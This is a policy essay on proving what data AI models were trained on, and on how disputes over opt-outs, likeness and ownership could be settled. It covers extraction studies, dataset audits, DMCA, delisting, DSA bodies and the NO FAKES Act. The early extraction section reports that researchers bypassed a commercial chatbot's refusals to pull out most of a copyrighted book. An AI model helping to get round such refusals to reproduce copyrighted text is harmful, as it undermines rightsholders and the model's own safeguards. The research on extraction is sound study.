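Extraction means getting a model to reproduce its training material. A long verbatim passage is much stronger evidence than a membership score. Even if a model could guess each word of an unfamiliar book correctly half the time, its chance of getting 100 words in a row right would be 0.5^100, or less than one in a million trillion trillion. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* therefore accepts extraction as sound proof. GEMA relied on this kind of evidence in its case against OpenAI over song lyrics.

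*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books. The researchers moved through each book in small steps, giving the model a passage and calculating how likely it was to produce the text that followed word for word. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, but little or nothing of most of the others.

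Chatbot companies train their models to refuse requests to reproduce copyrighted text, but *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) extracted long passages from four commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced up to 95.8% of a book once the researchers bypassed its refusals. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%.

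GPT-4.1's result shows why a failed extraction doesn't prove that a text was left out of training. A model may refuse to recite a text that it has memorised, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. The model may also have learned from a book without memorising any passage, as Llama seems to have done with many of the 200 books, all of which came from a collection that Meta used. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well membership inference detected it, so a negative result on one test doesn't predict a negative result on the other.

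Extracting a text from a model also doesn't prove that its developer ignored an opt-out. Cui and colleagues tested 2,622 sentences from websites and found that commercial models had memorised 382 of them, some from news sites that disallow AI bots. The models may have learned those sentences from copies on other sites or from pages collected before the ban. Short passages are even weaker evidence, since models can complete some of them without having trained on the text.

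Image models rarely reproduce a picture closely enough for this test. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tried to extract the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and recovered 109, or about 0.03%. With only twenty copies, the illustrator would be unlikely to get a match.

### Checking from inside

Someone with access to the dataset can search it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so outsiders can do this without permission. To make sure that their documents were new to the model, Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of this data for shared runs of 40 or more words and removed 156 documents. An author could check for a novel in the same way. The search would miss paraphrases and shorter extracts, and checking for pictures requires the fingerprints that registries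 use.

Open datasets have also let outsiders catch serious mistakes. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to known child abuse images in LAION's dataset. LAION withdrew the dataset, used lists from child protection organisations to remove 2,236 links, and published a new version in August 2024.

The developers of Apertus went further and applied websites' robots.txt opt-outs from January 2025 to pages crawled in earlier years. This filters out pages collected before a site opted out, as long as it had done so by then. They also published the code for rebuilding the dataset, so anyone can repeat the filtering to check it.

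Companies that keep their training data secret could let an independent body inspect it. Since January 2024, the non-profit Fairly Trained has certified generative AI companies that train only on licensed, public domain or similarly permitted material. It relies mainly on companies' written accounts of their data and procedures, so a company that lied could probably get a certificate. No leading general-purpose chatbot appears to be certified.

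A signed data manifest would make it harder for a developer to lie later about its training data. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every file, sorts the hashes into a list, and publishes a single signed code computed from the whole list. If the list were changed later, it would no longer match the code. To show that a drawing is absent, the developer reveals the two neighbouring entries that its hash would fall between. Because exact hashes match only identical files, this does not rule out a resized copy. Nvidia already signs models it publishes in its catalogue, but those signatures cover the finished weights, not the training data.

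A manifest also doesn't prove that the developer trained on the listed files and nothing else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that an auditor check this by repeating stretches of training from a log, as for unlearning, and by testing whether the model briefly does better on the data it should just have seen. They caught a wide range of cheating strategies in experiments with small models. No company appears to have let an outsider do this with a leading model.

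The number of stretches an auditor repeats determines what she can catch. Suppose she repeats a random 1% of the training steps. If the developer secretly added unlisted data at 500 steps, her chance of repeating at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. If it added the illustrator's drawing at a single step, her chance of repeating that step would be 1%.

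## Who decides when claims are disputed

An audit can show whether a developer left a drawing out of its training data, but not whether the person who requested the exclusion had the right to do so. Someone else may own the drawing, or may want the developer to use it, and an opt-out request often doesn't show that anyone else is involved.

### Six kinds of conflict

| Conflict | Hard case | Evidence that would settle it | Whose interests the request leaves out |
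|---|---|---|---|
| Two people claim the same work | The illustrator and her former studio both claim a character she drew there | Her employment contract, dated sketches, working files | The other claimant, and colleagues who helped |
| The owner licenses what the creator opts out | A publisher sells training rights in a picture book whose illustrator objects | The contract between them | Whichever of them did not write, and the author of the text |
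| The photographer consents and the person pictured objects | The group photograph | Proof that the face is hers, and any release she signed | The other people in the picture |
| An estate speaks for the dead | One daughter licenses a singer's voice and the other refuses | The will, probate records, any wishes he wrote down | The singer, historians, satirists |
| A block hits a namesake | A dentist shares the falsely accused man's name | Birth dates, home towns, occupations | Everyone else with the name |
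| A public figure wants accurate facts removed | A mayor asks a chatbot company to suppress her fraud conviction | The court record, its age, her present office | Voters and journalists |

Ownership disputes usually depend on contracts. In the United States, an employer generally owns what its staff draw as part of their job, so the illustrator could prove that she drew every line and still lose. The rules can also vary by country. Under American law, a co-author can generally grant a non-exclusive licence alone, while British law requires all co-owners to agree.

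A record label may object when its performer does not. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, the latest version of the likeness bill, would allow a label with an exclusive contract to sue over an unauthorised replica of its artist's voice. If a singer enjoys a fan's imitation but never authorises it, her label could still sue the fan.

An illustrator who has sold all her rights to a publisher has no rights left to reserve. A refusal in the file's metadata might stop some developers, because the IETF's draft rule gives priority to the strictest preference, but the publisher's licence would override it. Performers would be better off under the bill because a living person could not sell the right to their voice or face outright. Outside union agreements, a licence would also last at most ten years and have to describe the intended uses.

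Heirs would hold this right for ten years after a death. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by showing authorised public use. Selling old recordings counts as use, so the heirs of almost any recorded singer could keep renewing. Even Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate could register soon after the law took effect and control replicas of him until 2038. The bill has no rule for settling a disagreement between two daughters who inherit the right.

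### The available deciders

The developer usually decides first, because it receives the request. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have accepted some rules for handling complaints, set out in Measure 1.5 of the copyright chapter (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must name a contact point and let rightsholders, or representatives such as collecting societies, complain electronically. They promise to act on complaints diligently and "within a reasonable time", unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered.

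This channel covers breaches of the company's own commitments. The illustrator could use it if a crawler ignored robots.txt, but not to settle who owns the character. The measure sets no fixed deadline, offers no appeal and doesn't require the company to hear anyone else. The woman in the group photograph can't use it because she is not a rightsholder. Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish rightsholders' group, objected in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that the draft restricted complaints. A critic quoted in Piracy Monitor's *EU's AI Code of Practice includes transparency, copyright and security requirements* thought the complaint mechanism created legal uncertainty.

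Developers also have a stake in the result. They gain from refusing valid objections to training, but may grant weak demands for output blocks because a filter costs less than a lawsuit.

Data protection authorities can order a company to honour an objection, but they are poorly equipped to decide who owns a picture. Under the EDPB's scraping draft, a developer's legal basis depends partly on whether it respected copyright opt-outs. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) argues that only civil courts can decide whether a scraper infringed a private right, and that the authorities lack access to the licences and correspondence needed to judge. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, checks whether a provider follows its copyright policy but does not rule on who owns a picture.

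Courts can issue binding rulings on ownership, but they are slow. LAION copied Kneschke's photograph in 2021, and five years later he was still waiting for the final judgment. A ruling also generally binds only the parties, so a case between the woman and the photographer would not settle what the others in the picture can demand.

Collecting societies can resolve some ownership disputes much earlier, because they hold members' records and already divide royalties between co-writers. But they serve only members, and a society that earns commission on AI licences may not be neutral between a member who wants to license a work and one who refuses. The registry the EU is considering would not rule on ownership, so it would have to send rival claimants elsewhere.

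A mediator can propose remedies a court might never order, such as blurring one face and still paying the photographer. But mediation works only if both sides take part.

### Copyright notice and counter-notice

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) provides a procedure for disputed uploads. On YouTube, it works as follows:

1. The claimant fills in a form that identifies the work and the video.
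2. YouTube checks the form and, if it accepts the request, removes the video.
3. The uploader can send a counter-notification that explains their right to use the material and gives their address.
4. YouTube checks that the explanation is complete and clear, then forwards it to the claimant.
5. The claimant has ten business days to show that they have started legal action. Otherwise, YouTube restores the video.

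In the second half of 2023, YouTube removed 86% of the videos that people reported through its public form, according to Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*. Uploaders contested 7.5% of those removals, but across all its tools YouTube forwarded only 21% of counter-notifications. Fewer than 1% of counter-notifications led to a lawsuit.

When ownership of a work is disputed on YouTube, the outcome depends on who is willing to sue, because YouTube does not try to decide who owns it and considers itself unable to. This protects well against frivolous claims, since a liar will seldom go to court. But it does little for an honest illustrator who can't afford a lawyer. Even if she drew every frame of a video, it returns after ten business days unless she sues.

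Both sides also have to reveal who they are. According to Google, an uploader can ask for a copy of the removal request, including the claimant's full legal name and email address. That could deter an artist who works under a pseudonym from filing a claim.

Most disputes on YouTube end earlier, in Content ID, a system that automatically matches uploads against rightsholders' files. Uploaders disputed 0.4% of about a billion claims in those six months. They won 66% of those disputes because the claimant gave up or failed to reply within 30 days. In 2025, 10,698 claims went through the whole process without agreement, and again fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit, according to an article by the piracy news site TorrentFreak reposted on chat.macaw.me.

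### Search delisting after *Google Spain*

Search engines' duty to delist pages about people comes from the 2014 *Google Spain* judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A person fills in a form listing the pages, and Google's reviewers weigh the request against the public interest. They consider the person's role in public life and whether the page concerns that person's work or a past crime. If they agree to the request, Google removes the page from European results for searches of the person's name. If they refuse, they briefly explain why, and the person can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

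By February 2025, people had sent Google 1.73 million requests to delist 6.8 million pages, according to its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. Google had decided on 5.9 million of those pages and delisted 51.3% of them. Fortune (2018) reported a rate of 43.4% seven years earlier, so Google must have delisted roughly 56% of the pages it decided on in between.

Two of Google's examples show how much a person's role matters. An Austrian had faced legal proceedings, later dropped, over nationalist lyrics on an invitation to a fraternity event. Google delisted all 12 pages about this because the person had been a student at the time and not active in politics. A Bulgarian politician asked Google to delist 11 pages about allegedly illegal professional conduct, some of which also mentioned the politician's sexual orientation. Google refused because of the politician's current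 public role. It would probably also refuse a request from the mayor with the fraud conviction.

Most requests to Google come from private individuals, but Polskie Radio reports that companies and politicians in Poland are increasingly making them too. Google can decide without hearing from the publisher or readers, so protecting their interests depends on how well its reviewers understand them.

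This kind of individual review would be hard to extend to copyright claims. Google received delisting requests for an average of about 1,700 pages a day. In the first half of 2026, copyright owners asked Bing to remove about 1.4 million links a day, and Microsoft accepted 99.71% of them. A large do-not-train registry would receive a volume of requests closer to Bing's.

### Dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act

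The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or leave one up. They can appeal to the platform. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions users contested this way in two years. Users can also turn to an independent dispute body, usually for free. The body asks the platform for the post, reviews it and sends both sides a decision. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to comply with the decision.

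Appeals Centre Europe is one of these bodies. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them within its remit. It issued over 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. When it could review the post, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. In 72% of all its decisions, however, the platform had not supplied the material, so the user won by default. Counting those defaults as disagreements would raise the rate to 88%.

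The same problem affects the 84.4% reversal rate of User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for User Rights, report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that 66% of its decisions in one large group of cases were based on missing information. The European Commission's rate of 52% for the first half of 2025, cited in Creatives Unite's *DSA*, is closer to the centre's 59%. Even these lower rates cover only decisions that someone chose to challenge.

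Users who win a dispute often see little change. TikTok handled content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, but Meta's platforms did so in only about 13%. YouTube told Black Belt News Network that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed before sharing user data.

These bodies cannot hear a dispute about AI training, because the DSA procedure covers platforms' decisions about content and accounts. Appeals Centre Europe also excludes copyright and impersonation disputes. The woman might use such a body if a social network refused to remove the stranger's post.

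| | Copyright counter-notice | Search delisting | DSA dispute body |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the dispute is pending | The video stays down | The page stays in the results | The platform's decision stands |
| Who can answer the request | The uploader | Nobody has a right to | The platform |
| What silence does | The video returns if the claimant does not sue | Nothing | The user can win by default |
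| Who has the last word | A court | A data protection authority or a court | The platform, unless the user sues |

Many disputes at both YouTube and Appeals Centre Europe are decided by default because one side does not respond. YouTube's default decisions take effect automatically, whereas the centre's are only recommendations. Default decisions on AI opt-outs would also need to take effect automatically, because a developer that ignores a request is likely to ignore a recommendation.

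### False and abusive claims

Just over 6% of the videos reported through YouTube's public form were subject to ownership claims that its reviewers judged likely false. That was more than ten times the rate for its restricted copyright tools, and the 2025 figure was again above 6%. Some claimants impersonate a celebrity or a company, and others want to remove a competitor's video or an unflattering one. "Backdaters" pretend to have made a work before its real author did, and they would benefit from a do-not-train registry that accepted the claim of whoever registered first.

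Careless claims can do as much damage. One news channel added public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover to Content ID, which led to claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's own.

Automation makes both problems worse. Google's *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes* reports that the company found automated systems submitting delisting requests and has left this spam out of its statistics since 2017. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google Search processed over five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, many for pages it had never indexed.

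Restricting access would reduce abuse, but it would also exclude individual artists, who are the least likely to have another way to object. Requiring more evidence for larger claims seems fairer. A signed statement and a dated sketch could be enough to keep one drawing out of training, while somebody who claims 100,000 pictures should have to produce contracts or a collecting society's records.

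### What the accused can do under US likeness rules

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does little for a person whose post a platform has wrongly removed. It provides no counter-notice process and protects platforms from liability for good-faith removals. Platforms are under pressure to remove posts, and the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells people to report platforms that miss the 48-hour deadline. This imbalance is defensible for real intimate images, because a day online can do permanent harm, while a lawful image removed by mistake can be restored.

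NO FAKES covers much more speech, including political videos and songs. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, earlier drafts gave the person who posted a replica no formal way to contest its removal. The 2026 bill adds a counter-notice. Unless the claimant sues, the platform may restore the material 14 days or more after receiving the counter-notice, but it does not have to. Anyone who knowingly files a false claim or counter-notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the bill's exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing falsehood.

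A claimant can sign electronically, but the person who posted the material must sign on paper in front of a notary. The Free Speech Coalition, the American adult industry's trade association, warns in *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* that this could make it harder to fight bad-faith removals. Letting both sides sign electronically would solve the problem without delaying removals.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had gathered more than 16,000 signatures in support. The bill's sponsor, Senator Chris Coons, argues that every American should be able to decide how others use their voice and likeness. Senator Mike Lee and several colleagues worry that it could discourage lawful speech. The exceptions for news, parody and commentary are written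 to address that concern, but they help only if platforms are willing to apply them.

TikTok and YouTube support the bill, but the trade group NetChoice argues that it would push platforms to remove lawful material. A platform that makes no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. The bill partly addresses NetChoice's concern by limiting a platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. The objection is strongest for satire, because this limit does not cover a platform that recognises a replica and reasonably believes it to be parody.

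Low dispute rates do not show that people are content with such systems. The digital rights group EFF argued in 2021 that YouTube's users lacked the time and money to lobby for improvements, and could not protest by leaving because there was no real alternative.

### Block first or wait

A dispute can last weeks or years, so the developer needs a rule for the meantime. Let p be the probability that the objection is valid, U the harm of continuing a use that should have stopped, and B the harm of blocking one that should have continued. Blocking at once is better when

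```
p × U  >  (1 − p) × B,   which means   p  >  B / (U + B)
```

If wrongful use does nine times as much harm as wrongful blocking, the developer should block as soon as the objection has more than a 10% chance of being valid. If wrongful blocking does four times as much harm as wrongful use, the developer should wait until the chance exceeds 80%. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but it is often clear roughly how large they are and how easy they are to undo.

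For future training, the developer should exclude a disputed item until the claim is decided. A model trained on billions of items loses almost nothing if one is missing, and the developer can keep the file and use it in a later run if the objection fails. Training on the item is much harder to undo. National Law Review contrasts this with search engines, which can remove a result for one person at any time.

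False claims make little difference here. Even if 6% of a million objections were false, the developer would wrongly hold back only 60,000 images out of billions. As with false fingerprint matches, the main losers would be creators who wanted to license their work, and money can compensate them. A very large false claim could remove a whole archive, though, so the developer should ask for evidence before acting on very large claims.

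The developer should not alter an existing model's weights while ownership is in doubt. If the model's output could cause serious harm in the meantime, the developer can use a temporary filter.

Whether to filter at once depends on the output. An operator should immediately block sexual images of a real person and criminal accusations against a private individual that lack a reliable source. It should block the accusation rather than the name, so that the dentist can still use the chatbot. It should wait before suppressing accurate facts about the mayor or a parody of her. That block would be easy to lift after two weeks, but lifting it would not help anyone who had already voted.

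Temporary measures also need an end date. A block could lapse if the claimant doesn't answer a reply within 30 days, as on YouTube, and become permanent if nobody contests it. The claimant should not have to sue to keep the block in place. An independent body that was free for individuals and could bind developers would be a better next step than a lawsuit, but none appears to exist for AI training.

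### Deciding the group photograph

Suppose a photographer has licensed a picture of six people to an AI developer for training. One of them, a woman, finds the picture online and writes to the developer. She sends the page's address and a recent photograph of herself, and explains that a former partner has been trying to find her.

The developer first holds the picture out of its next training run. Her message gives the picture's address, so the developer can find it without face recognition and use a digital fingerprint of it to look for other copies. The developer compares her photograph with the picture and deletes the photograph afterward. It does not ask for a passport, because it has no reason to doubt her.

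It then gives the photographer two weeks to respond, without telling him why she objects or where she lives. He replies that he owns the copyright and that the developer has already paid him. Both points are true, but neither answers her objection, because his licence permits the developer to copy his work but can't waive her rights over her personal data. A release she had signed would be relevant, but he has none.

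The developer probably can't reach the other five, so it has to consider their interests itself. They lose nothing if one picture is left out of a training dataset, since leaving it out doesn't remove it from the web. The developer also has no compelling need for it. The balance might be different if she were a minister signing a treaty.

Her objection should therefore succeed. The developer should permanently exclude the picture and its copies from training and let the photographer keep his fee. If he insists on inclusion, the developer could blur her face and remove any caption naming her, provided nothing else in the picture identifies her. It should retrain an existing model over one photograph only if tests show that the model can reproduce her image, and it should filter that output until the next version is ready. If the developer refuses, she can complain to a data protection authority.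 A dispute over the fee should go to a civil court or a mediator, and she doesn't have to take part.
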